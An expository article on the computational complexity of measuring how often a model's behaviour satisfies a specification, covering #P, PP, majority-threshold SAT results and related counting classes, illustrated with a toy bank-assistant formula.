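# The computational hardness of estimating how much of a model's behaviour satisfies a specification

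## Models, specifications and the fraction that satisfies

Formal verification checks whether a program meets a written requirement. For a machine-learning model, this usually means determining whether any input makes the model break the requirement. Quantitative verification instead measures the share of the model's behaviours that meet the requirement. This is often more useful, since a large model will probably break most requirements on at least one input, and the people who deploy it want to know how often. The difficulty of computing the share depends on how one phrases the question. Some versions are as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, while others need only a few thousand random trials.

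### The definition

A model M takes an input x and returns an output M(x). For a language model, x is a prompt and M(x) is a reply; for an agent, M(x) is the whole sequence of actions. The input and the output together make up one behaviour. An input distribution D fixes how likely each input is: it might describe the messages that a bank expects from its customers next month. A specification φ is a test that returns 1 for an acceptable behaviour and 0 for an unacceptable one, and it may combine several separately checkable rules. The satisfying fraction is then

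p = Pr[φ(x, M(x)) = 1],

and the violation rate is 1 − p.

The test has to be quick, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the behaviour's length. The specification "the reply contains no account number" allows such a test, but "no reader will ever come to harm through the reply" does not, because nobody can settle it by inspecting the reply.

p accounts for randomness in both the draw of the input from D and the model's own choices. Language models usually sample each token at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable reply on one run and an unacceptable reply on another. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines its specifications to cover both neural networks that are themselves random and inputs that are uncertain, for instance because of sensor noise.

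We can turn this probability into a count by writing the model's coin tosses as a string r and treating r as extra input, so that M(x, r) is a deterministic function. If x consists of n fair random bits and r of k fair random bits, there are 2^(n+k) equally likely pairs (x, r), and p = N / 2^(n+k), where N is the number of pairs that pass the test. Computing p exactly is therefore equivalent to computing N.

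Some requirements do not fit the definition directly. Demographic parity, for example, is a fairness condition that compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision, so no single decision can pass or fail it. Checking it requires computing a separate fraction for each group and comparing them. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies this condition to a classifier for decisions such as hiring or credit approval.

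### A formula with eight cases

Complexity theorists usually state these problems in terms of Boolean formulas, whose variables are true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is an OR of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a CNF formula has a satisfying assignment.

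Take the formula

F = (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3).

A formula's variables can stand for features of a situation, and its clauses for rules. Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant. Let x1 mean that the assistant gives out account details, x2 that it transfers the customer to a member of staff, and x3 that the customer has passed an identity check. The clause "x1 or x2" is the rule that every customer gets the details or a transfer. The clause "not x1 or x3" is the rule that the details go only to customers who have passed the check.

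| x1 (details) | x2 (transfer) | x3 (checked) | x1 or x2 | not x1 or x3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | broken | kept | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | broken | kept | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | kept | kept | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | kept | kept | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | kept | broken | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | kept | kept | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | kept | broken | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | kept | kept | 1 |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy F, so "at least half of the assignments satisfy F" is true and "more than half" is false. Each rule alone holds in six assignments. No assignment breaks both, because an assignment can break the transfer rule only if x1 = 0 and the identity rule only if x1 = 1.

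A hypothetical assistant tosses one fair coin to decide whether to give out the details and another to decide whether to transfer the customer. If half of the customers have passed the identity check, all eight rows of the table are equally likely and p = 1/2.

### What the fraction counts

A statement such as "the assistant complies half the time" leaves open what one is counting. For the coin-tossing assistant, the possible readings give quite different figures:

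- Sampled responses: half of them are acceptable, which is p as defined above.
- Inputs: there are only two kinds of customer. Those who have passed the check get an acceptable response three times in four, the others one time in four. The share of inputs on which the assistant always complies is zero, and the share on which it complies more often than not is one half.
- Rules: an average behaviour keeps three quarters of the rules, although the assistant keeps neither rule every time.
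- Whole sequences: if a conversation consists of ten such exchanges, independent of each other, and the specification demands that all ten be acceptable, the fraction is 1/1024.

The satisfying fraction depends on the distribution as well as the model, so a figure given without its distribution means little. If 90% of the customers have passed the check, p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the assistant has not changed.

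### Five questions about one number

Once the fraction is fixed, one might want to know five different things about it, which discussions of verification often conflate.

Most verification tools for neural networks determine whether any violation of a requirement exists. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, show how little this can reveal, using a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never fall below zero. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs, or 87.7%, violate the requirement. The result would have been the same for a network with a single violating grid point. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that knowing a violation exists is not enough to judge how susceptible a network is.

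Marzari and colleagues point out that an engineer who knows the exact number of violations can rank two models that both fail the yes-or-no check, or see whether further training reduces the number. Counting requires a finite set of inputs, so they round the inputs to machine precision. In a continuous space, one would instead measure the share of the volume where violations occur.

A safety standard would naturally require p to be at least a given threshold. In *SAVER* (2024), a software toolbox for checking neural networks, the user specifies a set of safe outputs and a probability such as 99%, and the tool checks whether the network's output is in that set with at least that probability.

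The additive-error problem is to estimate the true fraction p to within a fixed distance ε. If p is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, any answer from 0.49 to 0.51 is acceptable.

An estimate of the violation rate to within a relative error ε must lie within a factor 1 ± ε of the true rate, however small that rate is. For F, whose violation rate is one half, this requirement differs little from an additive error. The difference is much larger for a model that violates its specification once in a million behaviours. An estimate of zero is then within an additive error of 0.01, but its relative error is 100%. A relative error of at most 10% requires an estimate between 0.9 and 1.1 in a million. Over a hundred million conversations, that model would produce about a hundred violations.

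### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Testing whether a number is prime is one such problem, though nobody had proved this until three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time algorithm in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

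NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that are quick to check. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is yes, and checking it takes one pass through the clauses. coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs. "Does this model comply on every input?" is in coNP because a single violating input, together with the coin tosses if the model uses any, proves that the answer is no.

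#P, pronounced "sharp P", contains counting problems instead of yes-or-no problems. The standard example is #SAT, the problem of finding the number of satisfying assignments, which for F is 4. Counting is never easier than deciding existence, because whoever has the count can see whether it is above zero.

PP contains the problems of deciding whether at least half of the possibilities satisfy a quickly checkable condition. Its standard example is Majority-SAT, where the possibilities are the assignments of a CNF formula. The close cases are the hard ones. A formula with 100 variables passes if it has 2^99 satisfying assignments and fails if it has one fewer, but the two fractions differ by less than 10^−30, which is too small for any practical number of random trials to detect.

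BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as one likes. One example is deciding whether two algebraic formulas, such as (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y², are always equal. Multiplying out long formulas can take exponential time, but if the two differ, they will almost certainly give different results for large random values of x and y.

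Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction quickly translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another whose answer also answers the original. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) gives a reduction that turns any CNF formula into a neural network with two-valued units that accepts exactly as many inputs as the formula has satisfying assignments. Any fast method for counting the accepted inputs of such networks would therefore give a fast method for #SAT. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

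An oracle is an imaginary procedure that answers one kind of hard question in a single step. An oracle for SAT can be used to find a satisfying assignment of F as well as to determine whether one exists. We first ask whether F is satisfiable with x1 = 1, then with x2 = 1 as well, and then with x3 = 1 too. The answer is yes each time, so (1, 1, 1) is a solution. If a formula with n variables is known to be satisfiable, n such questions are enough to find a solution.

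The five questions fall into these classes as follows, if the model and the test together may compute any quickly checkable condition.

| Question | Answer for F | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does any violation exist? | Yes, for example (0, 0, 0) | NP-complete; "does every behaviour comply?" is coNP-complete |
| Exactly how many violations are there? | 4 of 8 | #P-complete |
| Is p at least 1/2? | Yes | PP-complete; for CNF formulas, this requires clauses of unrestricted length |
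| What is p within additive error ε? | 0.45 to 0.55, for ε = 0.05 | Random sampling gives a fast answer for any fixed ε; a problem of the BPP type |
| What is the violation rate within relative error ε? | 0.45 to 0.55, for ε = 0.1 | NP-hard; a fast randomised algorithm with an oracle for NP can answer it |

Strictly, the entry for additive error applies to a yes-or-no version of the problem, because BPP contains only yes-or-no problems and an estimate is a number. The task in that version is to decide whether p is above or below a threshold when p is guaranteed not to be within ε of it. This guarantee excludes the close cases that make PP hard.

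The form of the specification also affects how hard it is to find a violation. If the specification is a CNF formula and the model can produce every assignment, finding a violation is trivial. Any assignment that makes all the literals in one clause false will do, and one exists unless every clause contains a variable together with its negation. Deciding whether a violation exists becomes hard when a violation requires every clause of some long formula to hold at once, because this amounts to solving SAT.

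Restrictions can also make the threshold question easy. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved that "at least half" can be decided in linear time when the number of literals per clause has a fixed limit, contrary to what much of the literature had assumed. The question is therefore easy for F, which has two literals per clause. Deciding "more than half" is easy with up to three literals per clause but NP-complete from four upwards. When clauses can be any length, the two versions are equally hard.

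### What "hard" means

A hardness result is about a family of instances of unbounded size. If P and NP are different, the theorems rule out a single method that handles every model and every specification, of any size, in polynomial time. For one fixed model, distribution and specification, p is a single number, and a program that prints it runs in constant time. No theorem of complexity theory rules out such a program or helps anyone find it. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved.

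The results also concern the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every fast method fails on some instances, even if most instances in practice are easy. For example, the travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, and deciding whether a trip within a given length exists is NP-complete. Yet Eurasia Review reports that Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and that by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single processor. Solving this one very large instance did not make the general problem any easier. Similarly, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* states that computing the fraction for neural networks is #P-hard even for uniformly distributed inputs, but that this does not determine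 which cases one can solve in practice.

Opinion on how fast the running time must grow shifted in the autumn of 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, held that SAT with three literals per clause needs a running time of at least 2^(δn) for some fixed δ > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic presented algorithms that count the satisfying assignments of such formulas with an exponent of roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted and rely instead on a weaker conjecture from 1990, which excludes only algorithms whose exponent is the input's length raised to a fixed power below 1. They show that many of the known lower bounds still hold with a marginally smaller exponent. The new algorithms still take far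 more than polynomial time, so the classes in the table do not change.

They are also useless for any formula that a person could write down. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) assumed that OpenAI's proof was correct, though it was still under independent review, and worked out its hidden constants. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time that the proof guarantees beats trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and clauses is itself a number more than a billion binary digits long. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that a bound of this kind "says nothing about any particular input size". Likewise, a lower bound doesn't settle whether the fraction can feasibly be found for a particular network with a particular number of inputs.

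## Exact counts and majority thresholds

Finding one acceptable behaviour can be easy even when counting all of them is as hard as any problem in #P. The standard example is a formula with at most two literals per clause. A clause such as "x1 or x2" implies that if either variable is false, the other must be true. An algorithm can find a satisfying assignment by picking a variable, giving it a value and following such implications. If they lead to a contradiction, it tries the opposite value. If that fails too, the formula has no satisfying assignment. Otherwise it keeps the values and continues with the remaining clauses, none of which contains a variable that already has a value. In F, setting x1 = 1 forces x3 = 1, and both clauses then hold.

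In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with two literals in each clause is #P-complete. Suppose a specification consists of two-literal rules and the model can produce every assignment. An algorithm can quickly find a behaviour that keeps every rule, or one that breaks a rule, if one exists. But a fast method for counting either kind would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

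### Why two literals are enough

This follows from the hardness of #SAT for clauses of any length. The reduction takes a formula with m clauses and gives each clause C a new marker variable z. For each literal l in C, it adds the two-literal clause "not z or not l", and it then removes C. A marker can be true only if the assignment to the original variables violates its clause, but it can always be false. An assignment that violates j of the original clauses therefore leaves 2^j ways to set the markers.

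If each true marker multiplies the count by a weight w, the assignment contributes (1 + w)^j instead of 2^j. At w = −1 this is 1 if j = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the weighted total equals the number of satisfying assignments of the original formula.

An ordinary count can include the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, but not a negative weight. To get the weight 2^k, we add k new variables u for each marker z, each with the clause "z or u". If z is false, all k variables must be true. If z is true, they are free and multiply the count by 2^k. The weighted total is a polynomial in the weight w of degree at most m, so m + 1 counts with different values of k determine it, including its value at w = −1.

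In F, four assignments break no clause and four break one, so the weighted total is 4 + 4(1 + w) = 8 + 4w. At w = 1, 2 and 4, the counts are 12, 16 and 24. The line through these points equals 4 at w = −1, the number of satisfying assignments of F.

The argument uses m + 1 counts to find a single count. A fast translation into one two-literal formula with the same number of satisfying assignments would prove that P = NP, because it is easy to check whether a two-literal formula has a satisfying assignment.

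### Counting without trying every assignment

#P-completeness leaves room for methods that take more than polynomial time but still beat trying all 2^n assignments. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 belongs to this group, and Dias and Lima explain how one version of it works. If 100 variables divide into two groups of 50 and no clause mentions both groups, one can count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the results. This takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not divide so neatly, so the algorithm changes what some clauses read, by an amount that depends on a number T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one. At certain other values of T it nearly splits into small groups. The total changes with T as a polynomial, so a limited number of values and slopes is enough to recover the count at T = 0.

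The clauses of F share the variable x1. Suppose we replace x1 in the clause "not x1 or x3" with (1 − T)x1 + T·x3. Each clause scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, though the altered clause can score in between when T is between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two scores and summing the products over all eight assignments gives 4 + 2T. At T = 1 the altered clause is "not x3 or x3", which does not depend on x1. Three settings of x1 and x2 satisfy the other clause, and x3 can take either value, so the total is 3 × 2 = 6. Since the slope is 2, the total at T = 0 is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the number of assignments that satisfy F.

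The slope takes the most computation because the rate at which the altered clause changes depends on x1 and x3 together. Larger formulas need many such rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances the computation these rates require against the size of the groups.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported in late October that OpenAI had verified its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are leading the independent review with Ryan Williams. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version covers a slightly weaker time bound that would still refute the hypothesis.

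The benefit also depends on how compactly one can write a problem as a formula. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural encoding for a graph with n vertices uses about n log n variables, which is too many for the claimed bounds to give a subexponential algorithm.

### From a threshold to a count

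For general formulas, deciding whether a model complies at least half the time is no easier than computing the exact fraction, even though the answer is a single bit. John Gill and Janos Simon, who introduced the class PP in the mid-1970s, proved that Majority-SAT is PP-complete and that anyone who can answer threshold questions can also compute exact counts.

Akmal and Williams set out the construction. To find out whether a formula F with n variables has at least s satisfying assignments, take a second formula G on the same variables that has exactly t = 2^n − s of them. Then add a new variable y and form

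H = (y or F) and (not y or G).

H is equivalent to F when y is false and to G when y is true. It therefore has #F + t satisfying assignments out of 2^(n+1), where #F is the number of assignments that satisfy F. This is at least half exactly when #F ≥ 2^n − t = s.

To check whether #F is at least 5 for the bank assistant's three-variable F, we set t = 3 and use "not x1, and (not x2 or not x3)" as G. This formula has three satisfying assignments: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). H then has 4 + 3 = 7 satisfying assignments out of 16, which is less than half, so the answer is no. To check whether #F is at least 4, we set t = 4 and use "not x1" as G. H now has 8 satisfying assignments out of 16, exactly half, so the answer is yes, and #F must be 4.

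Binary search finds the count for any formula. Each yes-or-no question halves the range of possible counts, so a formula with n variables needs at most n + 1 questions. With 100 variables, 101 questions are enough to find a count of up to 31 digits. One suitable G, easy to write down for every t, is the formula that is true exactly when the assignment, read as a binary number, is less than t.

One can do the same with a model by building a system that tosses a fair coin, runs the model on heads, and on tails runs a dummy program that complies with a known probability q. The combined system complies at least half the time exactly when the model's satisfying fraction is at least 1 − q. A tool that could always tell whether a system complies at least half the time could therefore answer the same question for every other threshold. Random sampling is not such a tool, because it cannot settle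 cases close to the threshold.

### Toda's theorem

Some questions about models combine an NP question with a coNP one, such as "is there a system prompt under which the model complies on every input?" Others have more layers, such as "for every prompt an attacker chooses, is there a filter setting that blocks every harmful reply?" The polynomial hierarchy contains all questions with a fixed number of such layers and a final condition that can be checked quickly.

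Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for #SAT can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. An oracle for Majority-SAT would also suffice, because *On Counting Propositional Logic* (2021) notes that oracles for PP and #SAT give a polynomial-time algorithm the same power.

Toda's proof begins by turning questions about whether a solution exists into questions about whether the number of solutions is odd. It uses a technique of Valiant and Vijay Vazirani that adds random constraints to a formula. Each constraint picks some of the variables and fixes whether an even or an odd number of them must be true, which removes about half of the solutions. If the formula has any solutions, the right number of constraints gives a reasonable chance that exactly one remains, which makes the count odd. Repeating this removes the layers one at a time.

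The remaining question is whether a count that depends on random choices is odd or even. Toda changed the counts so that every even count becomes a multiple of a large power of two, and every odd count becomes one less than such a multiple. He then added up the counts for all the random choices. The remainder when this total is divided by the power of two determines how many of the choices gave an odd count.

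If exact counting had a polynomial-time algorithm, so would every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, and P would equal NP. A SAT oracle is probably not enough for exact counting in polynomial time. If it were enough, the whole hierarchy would collapse to the problems that can be decided in polynomial time with that oracle, which most theorists consider unlikely.

### Short rules and a constant threshold

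The construction of H needs a formula G with exactly t satisfying assignments, but a formula with only short clauses cannot always have that number. For example, a two-literal clause excludes at least a quarter of all assignments, so no formula made of such clauses can have seven satisfying assignments out of eight. Akmal and Williams re-examined this construction hoping to prove Majority-3SAT hard, but the obstacle led them instead to their linear-time algorithm for clauses of limited length. The algorithm works for any fixed rational threshold. The best earlier method took exponential time.

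The algorithm is simple for two-literal clauses and a threshold of one half. It goes through the formula and collects clauses that share no variables. A random assignment satisfies each of these with probability 3/4, independently of the others. Three such clauses all hold with probability 27/64, or about 0.42, and the formula's other clauses cannot raise this. So if the algorithm finds three, fewer than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, and the answer is no.

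Otherwise it finds at most two clauses, which contain at most four variables. Every clause in the formula then contains at least one of these variables, since the search would have collected any clause that did not. The variables have at most 16 settings. In each setting, every clause already holds, fails, or shrinks to a single literal that fixes one of the remaining variables. If no clause fails and the fixed values do not contradict each other, the number of satisfying assignments for that setting is 2 to the power of the number of variables still free. Otherwise it is 0. Adding up the results gives the exact count.

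In F, the search collects "x1 or x2" and stops, because the other clause also contains x1. That leaves four settings of x1 and x2 to check. The setting (0, 0) violates the collected clause, so it contributes no satisfying assignments. The setting (0, 1) leaves x3 free and contributes 2. The other two settings force x3 to be true and contribute 1 each, so 4 of the 8 assignments satisfy F.

The same method works for lower thresholds but has to check more cases. For a threshold of 1%, 17 separate clauses are needed to rule a formula out, since (3/4)^17 is about 0.0075. With at most 16, there are up to 3^16, or about 43 million, ways to satisfy the collected clauses. Whenever the fraction reaches the threshold, the algorithm also finds the exact count. Valiant's result still holds because the hard two-literal formulas are those that only a tiny share of assignments satisfies.

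Three-literal clauses are harder to handle. A random assignment satisfies six clauses that share no variables with probability (7/8)^6, or about 0.449, so if the algorithm finds six, fewer than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. If it finds at most five, fixing their variables leaves a two-literal formula, whose solutions may again be hard to count exactly. In an extreme case, every clause contains the same literal. Making that literal true satisfies the formula, so at least half of the assignments satisfy it, but the exact count may be infeasible to compute. The algorithm checks for this case first and answers yes.

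If no literal appears in every clause, the algorithm examines the two-literal formulas that remain after fixing the variables. If one of these contains a very large number of clauses that share no variables, then some literal must appear in at least eight of the original clauses that otherwise share no variables. When this literal is false, those eight clauses all hold with probability at most (3/4)^8, or about 0.10. When it is true, the formula still has at least one clause without it, which holds with probability at most 7/8. The average of the two is below 0.49, so the answer is no. If none of the two-literal formulas contains that many such clauses, the algorithm can count the satisfying assignments exactly.

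To handle other thresholds and longer clauses, Akmal and Williams set aside a very small share of the satisfying assignments and count the rest exactly. As a fraction of all assignments, this count is a sum of a limited number of terms of the form 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so it cannot fall just short of the threshold. For example, if three such terms add up to less than one half, they add up to at most 7/16. As long as the share set aside is smaller than this gap, it cannot change whether the total reaches the threshold.

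The running time is linear in the length of the formula, but for three-literal clauses and a threshold of one half, the published analysis gives a constant factor of more than 10^118. Akmal and Williams describe that analysis as very loose. For lower thresholds, their bound grows as a tower of exponentials, and they left open whether a much better one exists.

### Where the easy cases stop

Small changes to the question make it hard again.

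| Question | Up to 2 literals | Up to 3 literals | Up to 4 or more | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least half satisfy the formula? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | PP-complete |
| Do more than half satisfy it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | PP-complete |
| Do at least half satisfy it, if one extra clause may have any length? | Polynomial | NP-hard | PP-complete | PP-complete |

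Adding the same new variable y to every clause of a three-literal formula shows why "more than half" becomes hard. Every assignment with y true satisfies the new formula, and these are exactly half of all assignments. More than half therefore satisfy it exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete to decide. The distinction between "at least half" and "more than half" has little practical importance by itself, since nobody would reject a model for complying exactly half the time instead of slightly more.

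If clauses can have any length, adding a single clause of n new variables turns "more than half" into "at least half", because it multiplies the fraction of satisfying assignments by 1 − 2^−n. With n = 3, F goes from 4 out of 8 to 28 out of 64, which is below half. A formula with 5 out of 8 goes to 35 out of 64 and stays above half.

A long clause corresponds to a rule such as "the reply cites at least one of these forty documents". One such clause is enough to restore the full hardness. The construction starts with a three-literal formula A, adds a new variable y to each of its clauses, and then adds the clause "not y or z1 or z2 or ... or zt", where the z's are also new variables. When y is false, the fraction of assignments that pass is the same as for A. When y is true, all assignments pass except the 2^−t fraction in which every z is false. The overall fraction is the average of these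 two, so it is at least one half exactly when the fraction for A is at least 2^−t.

The long clause changes the threshold in the question from one half to an exponentially small fraction. Delbert Bailey, Víctor Dalmau and Phokion Kolaitis had already proved that questions with such thresholds are PP-complete for formulas with three-literal clauses. The long clause cannot be avoided by making each of its literals true in turn and asking the short-clause question each time, because the yes-or-no answers for the separate cases cannot be added to get a total.

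### Why rewriting a network in short clauses does not help

One can rewrite any circuit as a formula with at most three literals per clause, so the linear-time algorithm might seem to apply to every model that runs on a digital computer. The rewriting gives each gate a new variable and adds clauses that force the variable to have the right value. For a gate that computes g = a and b, the clauses are "not g or a", "not g or b" and "g or not a or not b". A last clause requires the circuit's output to be true. Each input determines the value of every gate, so the formula has exactly as many satisfying assignments as the circuit has accepted inputs.

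The number of possible assignments, however, grows by a factor of 2^s for s gates, so a satisfying fraction of p becomes p/2^s. If we write F as a circuit with one gate for each clause and one to combine them, its 4 satisfying assignments out of 8 become 4 out of 64. For a circuit with a million gates, the question of whether p is at least one half becomes whether the formula's fraction is at least 2^−1,000,001. The algorithm for a constant threshold doesn't cover this question, and the one for one half would always answer no. The growth in variables also explains why the old hardness proofs for long clauses did not carry over to Majority-3SAT. The threshold question for networks remains PP-hard because networks can encode formulas with clauses of any length.

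The result applies directly only when every combination of the features in the rules is equally likely, which is rarely true of a trained model's behaviour. Suppose a specification has 100 two-literal rules with no features in common. A uniformly random assignment satisfies them all with probability about 3 in 10 trillion, but a trained model that breaks each rule independently in 0.5% of cases satisfies them all about 61% of the time. For such a model, finding three rules that share no features does not show whether the fraction is below half.

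### Thresholds inside other questions

Developers often control some of the variables and leave the rest to chance. E-MAJ-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the controlled variables makes at least half of the remaining cases pass. MAJ-MAJ-SAT is the problem of deciding whether at least half of the settings do so. Akmal and Williams note that researchers have used E-MAJ-SAT to study planning under uncertainty and the verification of differential privacy, a guarantee that published results reveal little about any one person.

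Suppose the bank can choose x1 (giving out the details) and x2 (transferring the customer), while x3 (whether the customer has passed the check) is random. Transferring without giving out the details passes in both cases. Giving out the details passes in one of the two cases, with or without a transfer. Doing neither always fails. The answer to both E-MAJ-SAT and MAJ-MAJ-SAT is yes, since three of the four settings of x1 and x2 pass in at least half of the cases.

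For general formulas, E-MAJ-SAT is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs checkable in polynomial time with a PP oracle. MAJ-MAJ-SAT is complete for PP^PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether most candidates pass such a check. Theorists therefore expect both problems to remain intractable even with a perfect counting tool.

Short clauses make both problems far easier. With two literals per clause, E-MAJ-SAT takes polynomial time. With three or more, it is NP-complete. It is in NP because a proposed setting can be checked by substituting it into the formula and running the linear-time threshold algorithm on what remains. A SAT solver could therefore in principle solve it without counting.

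Akmal and Williams gave a polynomial-time algorithm for MAJ-MAJ-SAT with two literals per clause and conjectured that one exists for every fixed clause length. Tantau proved the conjecture in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas* (2022). The proof relies on a locality property. If the fraction of assignments that satisfy a formula with short clauses is below a fixed threshold, then the fraction that satisfy some small group of its clauses is also below it. The group's size depends on the clause length and the threshold but not on the size of the formula. For two literals per clause and a threshold of one half, three clauses with no variables in common would be such a group.

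This turns MAJ-MAJ-SAT into an ordinary threshold question. A setting of the controlled variables is good if it leaves no small group of clauses below the threshold. Each group involves only a limited number of variables, so a formula with clauses of limited length can express this condition. The linear-time algorithm then determines whether at least half of the settings satisfy the formula.

Tantau also classified the "more than" question for every fixed clause length and every threshold. Akmal and Williams's methods had left most of these cases open, including whether more than three quarters of the assignments satisfy a formula with four literals per clause. Each case is either NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time. The polynomial cases are either about as hard as deciding whether a formula with two literals per clause is satisfiable, or solvable by circuits with a fixed number of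 layers.

Neither result covers conditional questions, such as whether the assistant complies at least 90% of the time among customers who have passed the check. If the condition is itself a formula with three literals per clause, even deciding whether it ever holds is NP-hard. Akmal and Williams showed how to answer the conditional question in polynomial time when the specification has at most three literals per clause and the condition only fixes the values of some variables. They listed the general case for short clauses as open.

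## Counting how many rules a system satisfies

The number of acceptable behaviours can run to dozens of digits, but a specification usually has few enough rules to list. If it has 20 rules, the number a system satisfies is between 0 and 20. How hard that number is to find depends on what counts as satisfying a rule.

Counting how many rules one observed behaviour satisfies is easy, because each rule comes with a quick test. For 20 rules, this takes 20 tests. For example, a bank's assistant might have one rule about identity checks and another about transfers. If it gives account details to a customer who has not passed the identity check, it breaks the identity rule but satisfies the transfer rule, so the count is one out of two. Counting is harder for rules about the system as a whole, because they also cover inputs that nobody has tried.

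### Rules that must never fail

One violating input refutes a rule of the form "the assistant never reveals an account number, on any input". Refuting the claim that at least 18 of 20 such rules hold requires showing that three of them fail, which takes at most three violating inputs. In general, counterexamples to m − k + 1 rules refute "at least k of m rules hold". A "no" answer therefore has a short proof, so deciding whether at least k rules hold is in coNP. Deciding whether at most k hold is in NP, because counterexamples to m − k rules prove a "yes" answer.

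"Exactly k hold" means that at least k rules hold and at most k hold. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class DP for such combinations of an NP condition and a coNP condition in *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)* (1984). Three rules are enough to make the problem as hard as any in DP. Suppose a system can produce every assignment, and A and B are two formulas. One rule forbids assignments that satisfy A, and two identical rules forbid assignments that satisfy B. Exactly two of the three rules hold if and only if A is satisfiable and B is not. Deciding this for arbitrary A and B is the standard DP-complete problem. Deciding whether a network's points need exactly four colours, if linked points must have different colours, is also DP-complete, according to Riege and Rothe's survey *Completeness in the Boolean Hierarchy* (2006).

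Binary search with an NP oracle finds the number of rules that hold by asking NP questions such as "do at least 10 of the rules fail?" Five questions are enough for 20 rules, and ten for 1,000. Asking about each rule separately takes more questions, but one can ask them all at once. Riege and Rothe report that the two approaches define the same class of problems, called P^NP[log].

Deciding which of two systems keeps more rules of the "never" kind is P^NP[log]-complete. It corresponds to deciding which of two lists contains more unsatisfiable formulas, and *A novel characterization of the complexity class ΘPk*, by Lukasiewicz and Malizia, proves that this problem is P^NP[log]-complete, as is the version for satisfiable formulas. Deciding whether system A breaks more rules than system B keeps is easier. That problem is in NP, because the answer is yes exactly when the two systems together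 break more than m rules, which can be proved by giving counterexamples.

All of these problems are probably easier than counting acceptable behaviours. In *Two Remarks on the Power of Counting*, Papadimitriou and Zachos showed that a single #P computation can replace the whole series of NP questions.

### Rules that must hold at least half the time

Some rules tolerate exceptions. Checking whether a rule holds on at least half of the inputs is a majority question, so it is in PP. When Gill defined PP, he left open whether checking that two such rules both hold is also a single majority question.

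The difficulty is combining the counts. Let a rule's gap be the number of equally likely cases in which it holds minus the number in which it fails. The rule passes if its gap is zero or more. We can assume that no gap is zero, because doubling every gap and adding 1 removes zeros without changing which rules pass. Adding the gaps doesn't work. For example, gaps of 1, 1 and −4 add up to −2, although two of the three rules pass. Multiplying them doesn't work either, because two negative gaps have a positive product.

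Beigel, Reingold and Spielman found a way round this by first turning each gap into a number very close to 1 or −1. For gaps from −4 to 4, one can use

P(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)²(x − 4)²

S(x) = (P(−x) − P(x)) / (P(−x) + P(x)).

When x is 1, 2 or 4, P(x) is zero and S(x) is exactly 1. When x is 3, P(x) is 2 and P(−x) is −4,900, so S(x) is about 1.0008. Negative gaps give the same values with a minus sign. The gaps 1, 1 and −4 now become 1, 1 and −1. Their sum is positive, which correctly shows that at least two of the three rules pass.

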